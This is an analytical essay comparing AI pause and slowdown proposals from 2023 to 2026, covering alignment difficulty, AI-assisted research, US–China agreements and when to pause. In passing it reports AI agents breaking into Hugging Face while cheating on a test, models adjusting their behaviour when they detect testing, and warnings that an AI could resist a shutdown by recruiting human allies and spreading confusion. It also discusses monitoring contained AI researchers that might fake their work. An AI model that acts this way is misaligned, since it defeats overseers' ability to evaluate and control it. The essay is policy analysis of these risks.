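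Belrose opposed a pause for two separate reasons. She thought a worldwide pause was probably unachievable, and that the powers needed to enforce one would be too dangerous even if it were achieved. She could still have opposed a pause on those grounds if she had become pessimistic about alignment.

Some people also wanted the same thing despite having different beliefs about difficulty. Elmore asked for an indefinite worldwide pause without claiming that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. She thought a pause would give alignment research time to succeed, keep people safe if it never did, and limit other harms such as job losses and misinformation. She also doubted that anyone could time a pause to the last safe moment, so she wanted to stop well before then.

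Alexander also considered the risk of going without advanced AI, which none of the three estimates covers. He put the chance that AI would destroy the world at about 20%, but thought that a world without advanced AI had a more than 50% chance of ending in catastrophe or steep decline within a century. He was therefore drawn to short, well-aimed pauses but not to a permanent one. Elmore objected that Alexander was treating AI development as the default. Quintin Pope, Belrose's co-author on *AI Is Easy to Control*, mainly feared that AI would concentrate power, and opposed any regulation that left it in the hands of a few large companies.

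Some of the disagreement was only about words. In the comments on Belrose's post, *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), Manheim complained that she was attacking a temporary pause by a few countries, when he had proposed a stopgap that would lead to international regulation. Someone replied that the two seemed the same. Manheim later said he had been most surprised by how misleading the terms were, and that many opponents of a pause were rejecting something its supporters had not suggested.

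### What has become of the assumptions

Several contributors cited GPT-4's good behaviour as evidence that alignment was succeeding. Belrose found it hard to imagine the model being much better aligned, except when users tricked it into saying harmful things. Barnett thought it understood and acted on most of the nuances of human morality about as well as an ordinary adult. Critics such as Rafael Harth and Steven Byrnes replied that a model trained to say nice things might still have other goals, so its good behaviour was no evidence of success. The debate did not resolve this disagreement.

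The failures of 2026, including the break-in at Hugging Face, weaken the optimistic argument because they show that good behaviour in a chatbot did not carry over reliably to later agents. They do not show that GPT-4 was misaligned, since it mostly answered questions and had few chances to act on its own. They also do not fully confirm the critics' view, because the later agents were only cheating on a test.

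Researchers' opinions seem to have shifted as well. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* (2026), a forum post, describes researchers as optimistic about how aligned their models were until the Hugging Face break-in became public, and much gloomier afterwards. This is one person's impression. That person had supported a pause but became warier of one after talking to a researcher at Anima Labs, so worse news about alignment does not always make people want a pause.

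Others have stayed optimistic. *Against Doom and Pause AI*, a personal website, collects statements such as one from a researcher who called aligning systems like current language models "fairly straightforward" and saw a good chance that ordinary research would solve the problem over the next ten years. Ten years may be optimistic for a hard scientific problem, but it is as long as the whole delay in *AI 2040*. If takeoff lasts a year or two, developers could lack a solution when they need it even if this researcher is right.

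The assumption about China has become outdated faster. Alexander's example gave the West a two-year lead, and one commenter on *How to think about slowing AI* guessed that the United States was at least one to two years ahead of the rest of the world. Under Alexander's rule, the six-month lead that Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 would allow a surgical pause of just under six months. Nobody in the debate would defend a pause of almost exactly that length, though this one would come at a more useful time.

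In 2023, Yudkowsky called the idea of relying on AI assistance with alignment research a reason to panic. Such assistance is now a large part of many plans for a slowdown, and Carlsmith thinks it helps a lot when time is short.

Governments have also shown that they can act faster than many participants expected. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* (2026). Anthropic could comply only by switching them off for everyone, and said that others could already reproduce the flagged vulnerability in rival systems. The order shows that a government can quickly take one company's models out of use, but it is weak evidence about whether several countries could stop training for years, which was the harder part of what Manheim and Bensinger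 wanted.

Critics of pausing still make some of Belrose's objections. *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* responds to Leicht's argument that the most likely pause would be a "second best" one, in which one country stops alone, and that this would be worse than no pause.

Some of the people and organisations involved have since changed what they ask for, and others have not. Elmore, who founded the US branch of the campaign group PauseAI, was still speaking at protests in 2026, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026). The Future of Life Institute asked for a six-month pause in 2023, and in 2025 it called for a ban on superintelligence with no end date. Aaron Scher's post for the debate, listed in the EA Forum's *AI Pause Debate (2023)*, was titled *It's not obvious that getting dangerous AI later is better*. Two years later he was the first-named author of MIRI's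 draft treaty for a halt that could last decades.

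## What do the proposals of 2025 and 2026 ask for, and what does each assume?

Plans for slowing AI down have become much more detailed since the 2023 debate. Four of them cover most of the range from a brief buffer to an indefinite halt. They differ in how long the slowdown would last, when it would start and what would end it. Each makes sense only under certain beliefs about alignment difficulty, AI assistance and durability.

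### An extra year or two without a halt

In his September 2026 essay, Amodei proposes that companies start improving AI more slowly now. They would keep training models but take enough time to align and safeguard each one, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He thinks the danger could grow quickly. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did little damage, but he worries that within six to twelve months an equally misaligned and more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

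His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators, such as the testing organisation METR, roughly the access its own employees have. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess both the training process and the finished model. Banking regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks in a similar way. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

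Anthropic has committed to the first step and begun working with evaluators. This alone does not slow anyone down. Evaluators can check whether a company is keeping a promise to wait, but someone must first make that promise or impose a rule.

In November, Amodei outlined a law that would impose such rules. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models, and the government could block a release, or even training and internal use, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. The law would also require embedded evaluators.

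The most novel part of Amodei's proposal is a speed limit on AI systems that improve AI. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait before using it in research on later models. Amodei suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified agency could lengthen substantially. He wants to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor, and that model builds the next, without people taking part or understanding what is happening.

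Anthropic has taken two smaller steps of its own. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company will try a 14-day version of the waiting period and that it delayed the start of its next model's main training by at least six weeks. Amodei said the company mainly wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, and that no security incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" when American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

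Critics replied that these numbers fall far short of Amodei's own goal of an extra year or two. After the September essay, the Swedish blogger Olle Häggström compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's proposal to slowing to 50. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) corrects the 50 to 85. Häggström assumes, optimistically in his view, that self-improvement would take six more generations of Claude to reach the dangerous level, so a 14-day wait for each would add up to twelve weeks.

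Six 60-day waits would add up to a delay of almost a year only if research stopped during each one. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) expect a much shorter delay because companies could keep working with their previous model. Amodei presents the 14 days as a first small step and the 60 to 90 days as a starting point. He also wants the government to block models that become more capable without matching improvements in safety and security. This could slow development by years or hardly at all, depending on how strict the agency is.

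The plan makes most sense if alignment is moderately hard. If it were easy, companies would not need the extra time, and if it took decades, a year or two would do little. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes Amodei's view as an "operational excellence" theory of alignment, meaning that good work and moderate caution can make the risk acceptable. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it, but accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. It is still unclear whether the same care will be enough for systems far more capable than the people checking them.

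Amodei also thinks well-directed AI systems will be among the best defences against AI that other people build carelessly. He calls current models an almost endless source of insight into how to build AI well, and does not believe this was true of the models of 2023. This is a reason to keep training new models during a slowdown, since developers can learn only from models that exist.

### A decade under an agreement between the United States and China

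*AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, is written as a year-by-year story. The AI Futures Project calls it "the least bad plan we currently know of".

In the story, several alarming advances in the late 2020s convince the American government that it cannot control AI while the race continues. It proposes joint regulation to China, which agrees. According to Astral Codex Ten, the team assumed that the United States would act wisely but tried to make every other country behave realistically. The team finds China's agreement plausible because its government has similar fears and is also losing the race, so an enforced tie would improve its position. This second motive would disappear if China caught up before the negotiations began.

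Neither country trusts the other, so the agreement depends on tracking AI chips. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, which only a few companies can design and only a few factories can make. They then find the existing chips, mostly in data centres too large to hide, and move them to licensed sites that both sides can inspect. The team estimates that these steps would account for 98.5% of all AI chips. The monitoring equipment would take another year or two to develop.

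AI then continues to improve, but under a ceiling on capabilities that both governments raise together. In the mid-2030s they stop raising it at about the level of the most gifted people. Billions of AI systems then work on alignment while other AI systems watch them and report anything suspicious to people. At first, the plan depends on people being able to contain these systems and still get useful work out of them, rather than on the systems having good aims. The team does not expect such containment and use to be possible with a superintelligence.

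Alexander says this could provide tens of billions of researcher-years of work. Ten thousand human researchers would need two million years to do twenty billion researcher-years. This scale is why the AI Futures Project can consider alignment very hard and still hope to solve it in the 2030s. The calculation is much less reassuring if the research has to wait for slow experiments, or if the systems produce work that looks convincing but is wrong. Alexander acknowledges the second danger, and much of the early research would go into making the systems trustworthy enough not to fake the rest.

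The length of this stage is less clear than the plan's title suggests. Alexander describes about ten years of work by AI systems at the top human level, but stopping in the mid-2030s and reaching a solution around 2040 would leave only about five. The full ten-year delay starts in 2030, and much of it is spent building the inspection system and carefully raising the ceiling.

The delay ends when people are very certain that the AI systems are aligned, which happens around 2040 in the story. Governments then give aligned systems the final say over the most dangerous decisions, such as launching nuclear weapons. Superintelligence follows soon afterwards, but Alexander says it comes so soon only to keep the story moving. If the aligned systems said they needed until 2100 to be sure about superintelligence, he would give them that long, because they would already be preventing wars and broken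 agreements.

Waiting is risky even before that point. The agreement could collapse, and Alexander mentions two other dangers that set a rough limit on its length. One country might secretly train a military AI on the missing 1.5% of chips, which the team calculates would take somewhat more than a decade to become decisive. Chips and algorithms would also keep improving, until people could train dangerous AI on equipment small enough to hide. The choice of a decade therefore reflects guesses about both how long the agreement would be safe and how long alignment would take.

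This plan gives up fewer of AI's benefits than the other long delays. Rodriguez and Cox note that the economy still roughly doubles every year during the slowdown, and Alexander expects AI at the top human level to cure cancer by 2035. Someone who opposes a slowdown because it would delay medical progress therefore has less reason to oppose this plan than a halt at today's level.

Readers debated the plan when the AI Futures Project announced it online. One feared that controlling data centres would not be enough, because researchers might discover and publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Another replied that the plan already includes significant attempts to slow algorithmic progress. A third suggested relying instead on tight limits on the supply of chips and slower progress in algorithms, and thought this alone could gain 15 to 30 years in many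 cases.

The longest argument was about what people would do with even more time. One reader wanted to spend it on raising human intelligence, so that wiser people could decide whether to build superintelligence. A member of the scenario's team doubted that the enhancement could reach most of the population within thirty years. Someone who thinks AI systems can do the alignment research also has less use for the extra decades.

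### A halt that could last decades

The treaty Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 would stop AI much earlier, before it could automate AI research. It would take effect as soon as governments were willing to adopt it. The AI Futures Project includes this plan in its scenario as an alternative called Plan S, and a member of the team said it "might even be better" than *AI 2040: Plan A*.

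The treaty would limit the computation used to train a model, measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations in the training run. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. These limits are strict enough to rule out training a model like China's DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the maximum. People could keep using existing models, and governments would allow specialised AI such as self-driving cars.

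To enforce the limits, governments would locate and monitor AI chips. Nobody could keep chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Countries that tried to build superintelligence anyway would first face diplomacy and sanctions, and then, if necessary, efforts to disrupt their projects. The council in charge would start with only the United States and China as members, and other powerful states could join later.

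The treaty would also ban some research, which Scher and colleagues admit is normally a bad idea. They propose the ban because better algorithms cut the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability to about a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take about 4 × 10²¹ in five years, little enough that a developer could train it without approval or monitoring. Governments could lower the thresholds each year, but they would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues expect a research ban to affect only thousands or tens of thousands of people, because few others have the necessary skills.

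They do not set a date for lifting the halt, but suggest waiting for a long record of success in alignment research, agreement that the methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored project that could develop AI cautiously. These conditions would be hard to meet quickly even if someone had a brilliant idea about alignment next year, because a track record takes years to build and governments would still have to set up the controls.

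People can support the treaty without thinking alignment nearly impossible. MIRI's leaders are close to that view, but Scher and colleagues claim only that success is far from guaranteed and that nobody knows how much work remains. They argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable, and that other industries take strict precautions against dangers hundreds of times less likely. Someone who gave alignment a 90% chance of success could therefore support the treaty, as could someone who cared mainly about unemployment or war.

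The 10% argument is strong, but it leaves out the risk that would remain under the treaty. Suppose the chance of extinction is 10% without a halt, and 8% with one because the agreement might collapse or a secret project might succeed. The halt would lower the risk by only two percentage points, and supporters would have to weigh that reduction against decades without more advanced AI. If the remaining risk were 1%, the case for a halt would be much stronger. Scher and colleagues list drawbacks including lost benefits, the end of the American lead and new opportunities for authoritarian control, and conclude that racing is still more dangerous.

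Scher and colleagues place little weight on AI help with alignment research. They think automating this research might work if companies were much more careful than they are now, but call relying on it an irresponsible gamble. This is the main difference from *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which people build AI at the top human level so that it can do this work. Scher and colleagues would rather people not build such systems until they know how to align them.

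Durability is the hardest requirement. A pact between the United States and China without worldwide enforcement might last only a couple of years before another country caught up. Even with enforcement, the treaty would leave existing chips in use, so a country that broke it might build superintelligence quickly. Scrapping the chips and the factories that make them could give the rest of the world a decade or more to react. Scher and colleagues chose the more permissive version because they hoped governments would accept it more easily. They say the political will for even this version does not exist yet, and propose starting with measures that build confidence between countries.

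### Plans sorted by political will

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, started from this lack of political will. His 2025 essay *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* discusses what people worried about misalignment should do under different amounts of support from governments and companies, rather than recommending one length of slowdown.

In Greenblatt's Plan A, governments reach a strong international agreement that mostly ends the race and gives developers around ten years. In Plan B, the American government treats its companies' lead as a top national security priority, which allows one to three years of work on misalignment. In Plan C, governments do little, but the leading company is willing to use much of its lead of a few months for this work. In Plan D, the leading company does not take the problem very seriously, and a small group of concerned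 employees has to do what it can with almost no extra time.

Alignment is equally hard in all four of Greenblatt's plans. He expects the risk of an AI takeover to rise as political will falls, so he would prefer the plan that allows ten years, but he still wants researchers to prepare for the others. Someone who works on Plan D may therefore believe that alignment needs a decade but doubt that anyone will provide one.

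The shorter plans also depend more on AI systems. If the work would take human researchers ten years, a company with six months would need to do it twenty times as fast. It would have to use AI systems for most of the research, with little time to check whether it could trust them. Political will thus affects how much developers must rely on AI assistance, even if they think it is no more reliable than before.

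The AI Futures Project uses the same letters differently. Its Plan A resembles Greenblatt's Plan A, since both involve an international agreement and about ten years. But its Plan B is a fallback if negotiations with China fail, and includes efforts to slow China down. Greenblatt's Plan B doesn't depend on negotiations having failed, and the government in it might not even be worried about misalignment.

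Amodei's proposal fits none of Greenblatt's categories exactly. The six-week delay and the 14-day wait are a small example of Plan C, in which a company slows down by itself. The proposed law would be closer to Plan B if it produced the extra year or two that Amodei wants. Amodei's third step could lead towards Plan A, but he expects coordination with authoritarian governments to be difficult.

### One or two years against many

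The sharpest criticism of Amodei's second essay is the AI Futures Project's reply of 1 December 2026, in which Lifland argued that getting to very low risk would take many years of slowdown and therefore probably a deal with China. They disagree mostly about how hard alignment is and how much AI can help with it. If the work will take many years even with AI's help, as Lifland believes, an international agreement is almost certainly needed, but if a year or two could make a great difference, as Amodei believes, a domestic slowdown could be very valuable.

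Even Amodei's year or two may be longer than the United States can slow down alone. If China is still only about six months behind, a one-year slowdown would exceed the US lead by at least six months, so the United States would also need to slow China down or reach an agreement with it. Amodei wants to do both, by restricting advanced chip exports and pursuing coordination. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei thinks the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and supports three bills for dealing with China, including one on chip security.

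Anthropic makes a longer case for this advantage in a paper on AI leadership in 2028, arguing that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power and mainly need to avoid squandering it. A lead in chips could grow into a longer lead in AI if export controls work. Someone who expects this has more reason to believe a domestic slowdown of a year or two is possible than someone who looks only at how close today's models are.

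Amodei rejects a pause for three reasons. He does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, he expects great benefits from AI, and he believes people can build it safely. All three are serious objections, but they are stronger against some kinds of pause than others.

An authoritarian government with a decisive lead in AI could do lasting harm even if its systems were perfectly aligned with its wishes. This is a strong reason not to stop AI development alone for long, but a much weaker objection to an agreement that stops both sides, provided each can check on the other. The AI Futures Project accepts the objection in part, since the pause it proposes would end if China insisted on racing. The remaining disagreement is about how hard to try for an agreement first.

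Amodei may well be right that a pause is infeasible. Scher and colleagues agree that governments are not ready to accept a halt, and *AI 2040: Plan A* assumes from the start an unusually wise American government. By the end of November, the White House had set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which is useful but much less than inspecting each other's data centres. But political will can change. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* notes that in 2026 more than 1,000 employees of frontier companies signed an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI.

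The benefits lost to a pause depend on how capable AI is when development stops. A halt at today's level, as in MIRI's treaty, could delay cures for decades, and people would die of diseases that more advanced AI might have cured. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* avoids much of this loss by allowing AI up to the level of the best human scientists. Lost benefits are therefore a much stronger objection to MIRI's treaty than to *Plan A*, though even *Plan A* would delay discoveries that only a superintelligence could make.

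Amodei also has a more practical reason to keep Anthropic at the frontier. He believes the company can pull its rivals towards safer practices, in what he calls a "race to the top". Anthropic asks new hires to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in it. He thinks this works best for the company in the lead, but admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz, who considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate, does not think the influence is worth the extra speed.

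That leaves the belief that people can build AI safely, which is the main point of dispute. Amodei and Lifland may be further apart in their standards than they appear. In September Amodei wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and in November that the right choices could make it very small. Cutting the risk from 40% to 20% would greatly reduce it without making it very small, so Lifland could accept the September claim and still reject the November one.

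The AI Futures Project does not claim to meet the stricter standard either. If Kokotajlo is right that a 15% risk would remain even under *AI 2040: Plan A*, neither the group's main plan nor a year or two of domestic slowing could make the risk very small. The group's stated goal is to prevent dangerous AI until people know with high confidence how to build it safely, which is close to MIRI's condition for lifting the halt it proposes. The group accepts more risk than that in *AI 2040: Plan A* because it does not expect an agreement to last long enough to remove the risk.

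Both sides still agree on many of the next steps. Lifland supports Amodei's proposals for risk assessments, independent tests and embedded evaluators, and agrees that governments should be able to block dangerous models. Lifland also supports the waiting period, but would make it longer.

Amodei and the AI Futures Project disagree about what a government should limit. Amodei prefers to block a model when its abilities grow faster than its safeguards, and the AI Futures Project prefers to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. A regulator can apply Amodei's rule only if it can tell how safe a model is, and Lifland warns that the science of risk assessment is too weak to avoid contested judgements. A cap would slow safe and dangerous research alike, but it would work even if nobody had a reliable test for alignment, so it is more attractive to people who have less trust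 in such tests.

The table compares the four proposals. Some of the beliefs in it are inferences from what the plans would need in order to work.

| Proposal | Length | Start | What ends it | Alignment difficulty | AI assistance | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei: pacing without a halt | An extra year or two before critical capability | Now | No fixed end; each model goes ahead when its safeguards are good enough | Moderate: careful developers can make the risk very small | Useful, and current models are worth studying | Limited by the lead over China unless export controls or an agreement extend it |
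| Astral Codex Ten on *AI 2040: Plan A* | About ten years, to around 2040 | Late 2020s, with a stop at top human level in the mid-2030s | Great certainty that AI systems are aligned | High, but perhaps solvable in a decade | Essential: contained AI systems do most of the research | A decade or two under a verified agreement between the United States and China |
| Scher and colleagues: worldwide treaty | Potentially decades | As soon as governments agree, before AI can automate AI research | A long record of success, expert consensus and strong controls on misuse | Probably high, and too uncertain to gamble on | Too risky to rely on | Decades, if enforcement is worldwide |
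| Greenblatt: Plans A to D | Around ten years, one to three years, a few months or almost none | Depends on political will | The available time runs out or the work succeeds | The same in every plan | More necessary as time gets shorter | Set by the support of governments and companies |

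## Is it better to pause early or close to dangerous capability?

Of the plans above, MIRI's treaty would stop AI before it can automate AI research, while in *AI 2040* the long stop comes only once AI matches the most gifted people. The timing matters because many people expect to get only a limited amount of delay, so using a month of it in 2026 may leave one less month for later. If governments and companies could keep up a slowdown for as long as they liked, they could start at once.

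### Learning from the models that exist

The usual reason for waiting to pause is that alignment research is experimental, so researchers need models that show the faults they want to fix. In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, Belrose argued that a pause in 2023 would slow this research by leaving only GPT-4 and weaker models to test ideas on. She pointed out that before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, alignment researchers had nothing resembling a general intelligence to study, so they worked on theory, philosophical argument and toy experiments. Belrose thought most of that early work had proved useless or misleading, and she expected a pause to bring back the same conditions.

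Amodei takes a similar view of a slowdown in 2023, but not of one in 2026. He compares slowing down for the sake of alignment in 2023 to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or carry out serious deception, cheating or cyberattacks, so researchers had few examples of these faults to study. By the summer of 2026 they had examples such as OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face.

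The argument for delaying a pause until there are better models to study has no natural stopping point. Researchers will probably learn something from a 2028 model that they can't learn from today's, and something more from a 2029 model, so a person who always waits for a better model never pauses. Amodei's description of current models as a gold mine also counts partly against waiting. If there is almost no end to what researchers can learn from current models, they could stop building new ones and still have years of work to do. The case for training more models depends on researchers learning much more from new models than they still can from current ones.

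Stronger models may also be harder to learn from. In a November lecture, Christiano said that AI systems can tell when someone is testing them and already adjust their behaviour to what they think the tester is looking for (Gibbs, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, 2026). A researcher with a more capable model then has a better example of the danger but less reason to trust its behaviour in tests.

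### Critical windows

Even people who favour waiting to pause think some late months are more useful than others. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* describes a "critical window" just before AI becomes dangerous, the range of capabilities in which preparation does the most good. Alignment researchers can then experiment on models similar to the ones they worry about, and AI systems can do more of the research.

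The idea is easy to write down. Let c(t) be the capability of the best models at time t, and let w(c) be how much a month of alignment work is worth when models have that capability. The total value of the work before AI becomes dangerous is then

W = ∫ w(c(t)) dt,

which just means adding up the months, each multiplied by its worth. A slowdown helps most if it keeps capabilities for a long time at a level where w is high.

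A short pause well before the window delays it by the length of the pause but does not lengthen it. Developers then pass through the window at their old speed, or possibly faster if an overhang has built up. Suppose the window would have lasted ten months, but progress after an early six-month pause is a quarter faster. The window then lasts eight months. Researchers have gained six early months and lost two from the window, which is a bad trade if a month in the window is worth more than three early ones.

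Some modelling supports this. Lifland reports that, in the AI Futures Project's model, Anthropic's six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, an estimate the group thinks is slightly too low. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if the company kept it up throughout takeoff. The two measures restrict different things, so the comparison isn't purely about timing, but it shows that a single training delay achieves little while research continues.

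The essay proposes slowing down before the window and throughout it, with limits that governments can tighten or loosen as they learn more. These limits would mainly cover the computing power that companies use for research, because the final training run uses only about a tenth of it. But nobody can be sure where the window begins or whether they are already inside it. The longer developers stay there, the more time somebody has to steal a nearly dangerous model.

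### Reasons to stop sooner

Many supporters of an early pause do not think anyone will recognise the last safe moment to stop. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late*, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. A developer who plans to stop one step before the dangerous model has to know which model that is, and may have to rely on tests that the model can detect.

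In *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?*, the campaign group PauseAI borrows Stuart Russell's rule that when nobody knows the deadline, people should act as if it were the shortest plausible one. PauseAI adds that protests, lobbying and a treaty could take many years, so people who want a pause in 2028 may need to push for it now. The rule is less convincing for anyone who expects only one short pause, because following it would have meant using that pause in 2023. PauseAI avoids this problem by asking for a pause with no fixed length.

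A late stop could also meet resistance from AI itself. According to Gibbs, Christiano warned in Toronto that an AI system working against a government could recruit human allies and spread confusion. Ordinary people might not know whether the AI was out of control or whether officials and companies were abusing it. A government that stopped development earlier would be less likely to face this resistance.

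Another reason to pause early rather than late, according to Carlsmith, is that the rest of the world may become more dangerous as AI improves. For example, AI could put biological weapons within reach of more people before anyone has built good defences. A year's pause would then be riskier at a high level of capability than at a low one.

Supporters of an early stop also draw a different lesson from Belrose's history. One of them argued in an online exchange that people have put almost no effort into theoretical alignment, relatively speaking, so its poor results prove little. The record fits both readings, because a small group made little progress without good models to experiment on, and nobody knows whether a group a hundred times larger would have done better. A pause in 2026 would leave researchers with far more to study than they had before GPT-3, since today's models would still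 exist. PauseAI would let developers train bigger ones if they first showed that the training run was safe.

If theory and existing models turned out not to be enough, governments could lift the pause and let development continue slowly. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks the risk of not restarting for an extremely long time is low, and compares people who fear it to someone on fire who refuses help because they might never get warm again. The forum writer wolajacy (2026) disagrees in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, arguing that AI progress depends on a rush of investment that would be hard to revive, so a pause would probably bring an AI winter in which only gradual chip improvements drove progress.

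The fear that investors will leave and progress will stay slow after a pause is hard to combine with the fear of an overhang, in which AI leaps forward when the pause ends. Either could happen, but both together are unlikely. A slow restart would be a loss to people who want AI's benefits soon, but many who want a pause would welcome it.

A pause can also be designed to be easy to reverse. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes one in which a single company stops its capability research, moves staff to alignment and products, and starts training again if nobody else pauses.

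### Christiano's argument from security

Christiano's case for pausing now rests on how easily someone could steal what the companies build. He starts from the possibility of an intelligence explosion within the next year. He thinks that at some point in a fast explosion, people would quite likely lose the ability to control the systems they were producing. A careful company would then want to slow down partway through, and perhaps hold back a model it had already built.

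Weak security could make a late pause impossible. Christiano sees a good chance that the held-back model, or the techniques for building it, would leak or be stolen. If China stole them, the company would face a rival with the same technology and perhaps no intention of waiting. As Patel summarises the danger, companies could see their models misbehaving and still be unable to slow down. Christiano therefore wants companies to pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their weights and research secrets.

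He focuses on algorithms rather than chips, which makes practical sense because a thief can copy a model or a research method onto a drive but cannot carry off a data centre. A better method also makes the thief's existing chips more useful, but a thief cannot steal it before researchers discover it.

Model theft is a serious problem for a surgical pause, because the lead it depends on could shrink to almost nothing if somebody steals the model. Christiano also doubts that the companies' risk assessment and governance are mature enough to notice trouble in time. Holden Karnofsky argued in *We're Not Ready* (2023) that a stolen model could become more dangerous later, as people found better ways to enhance it, so training even slightly larger models added to the risk.

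Someone fairly optimistic about alignment can accept Christiano's argument, because it is about keeping the ability to stop if necessary. How much they would be agreeing to depends on when the pause would end. *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) describes a pause on certain kinds of algorithmic progress until security has improved substantially. Mowshowitz describes one that lasts until both security and alignment are ready. The second could be far longer, because a company can test its security by hiring people to attack it, but has no comparable test for the alignment of a superintelligence.

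The argument is weaker if only American companies pause. Chinese companies would keep improving their own algorithms, and if securing the American models took longer than the American lead, there would be little left worth stealing by the time they were secure. It would also be hard to check that everyone had stopped, and Carlsmith lists the difficulty of verifying limits on algorithmic research among the main obstacles to a long halt. But a company that expects an intelligence explosion soon has good reason to put security first even if its rivals keep going, because they could otherwise steal its research.

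### Slowing down or stopping

Slowing AI development without stopping it is one way to avoid having to choose the right moment to pause. In an online exchange in 2026, one participant proposed starting as soon as possible and slowing progress so that an advance as large as 2025's would take five to ten years. Researchers would keep getting new models to study. Governments would not have to decide when to end the slowdown, because it would last until superintelligence arrived. If superintelligence were two years away at the 2025 pace, it would take ten to twenty years under this proposal.

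A critic replied that these advantages apply equally to a pause. If researchers needed more advanced AI to make progress, governments could lift the pause and increase capabilities slowly. The right speed is hard to choose, as is the right moment to pause. In response to the question of how anyone would know that it was safe to end a pause, the critic asked how anyone would know that it was safe to continue scaling, which means training ever more capable models. In the critic's view, the only extra evidence from scaling is that everyone is still alive, or that it is too late. The critic also thought that governments could enforce a pause more easily, but later conceded that few people had worked out what a slowdown would look like.

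The critic is right that developers have to judge the next model in either case, but dismisses too much of what they learn by continuing. Researchers learned a good deal about how agents behave from the break-in at Hugging Face, and no one died. A pause and a slowdown differ most when nobody can tell whether the next model is safe, because developers would wait during a pause but would still build the model during a slowdown, only later. People who expect good tests to be ready in time will see little to lose by continuing, while those who don't will want developers to wait by default.

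Another participant wanted development to halt until scientists broadly agreed that they understood the most powerful existing systems, then advance a step and halt again. They compared aligning future AI to making jet airliners safe when engineers do not yet fully understand why their turboprops stay in the air. Carlsmith also warns against planning for a single pause after which the race resumes, and prefers safety standards that apply at each new level of capability. A post on the blog Planned Obsolescence combines early and late restraint. Its author thinks the most important pause comes just before a model that could make people obsolete, but would start slowing down now and slow down more later.

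### Splitting twelve months

A simple example shows what the choice depends on. All of its numbers are invented. Suppose the world can manage exactly twelve months of pause. Each month taken now yields one unit of alignment research, and each month taken just before dangerous capability yields k units. There is a probability p that people miss the late moment, because they do not recognise it or because theft forces them to carry on, and the late months then yield nothing. If people take e months early and the rest late, the expected amount of research is

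e + (1 − p) × k × (12 − e).

| Assumptions | 12 months early | 6 early and 6 late | 12 months late |
|---|---|---|---|
| A late month yields 10 times as much; 20% chance of missing the moment | 12 | 54 | 96 |
| A late month yields twice as much; 60% chance of missing the moment | 12 | 10.8 | 9.6 |

Let p be the chance of missing the moment to pause, and k be how many times as much research a late month of pause yields as an early one. Waiting gives more research on average whenever (1 − p) × k is greater than 1. If a late month yields ten times as much, waiting is better as long as p is below 90%, but if it yields only twice as much, p must be below 50%. One participant in a separate online discussion thought a tenfold difference was plausible because AI could do much of the work by then.

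These averages don't show the risk of ending up with nothing. Under the first set of assumptions, if alignment takes only 10 units of research, twelve early months would certainly be enough, while twelve late months would succeed only 80% of the time. If it takes 30 units, twelve early months would certainly fall short, while twelve late months would still have an 80% chance of success. Ten early months and two late ones would match the better option in both cases.

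If a pause can total only twelve months, people who think alignment is very hard have more reason to save some of it for later. Yet the people who want to stop earliest are often the most pessimistic about alignment. They want to start now because they reject the twelve-month limit and think the pause should last until someone has solved alignment.

An early pause could also make a later one more likely, because it might leave governments with inspectors, laws and experience of stopping. If six early months cut the chance of missing the moment from 60% to 30% in the second row, an even split would yield 14.4 units, more than using all twelve months early or all twelve late. But if the early pause produced no clear results, people might refuse a second.

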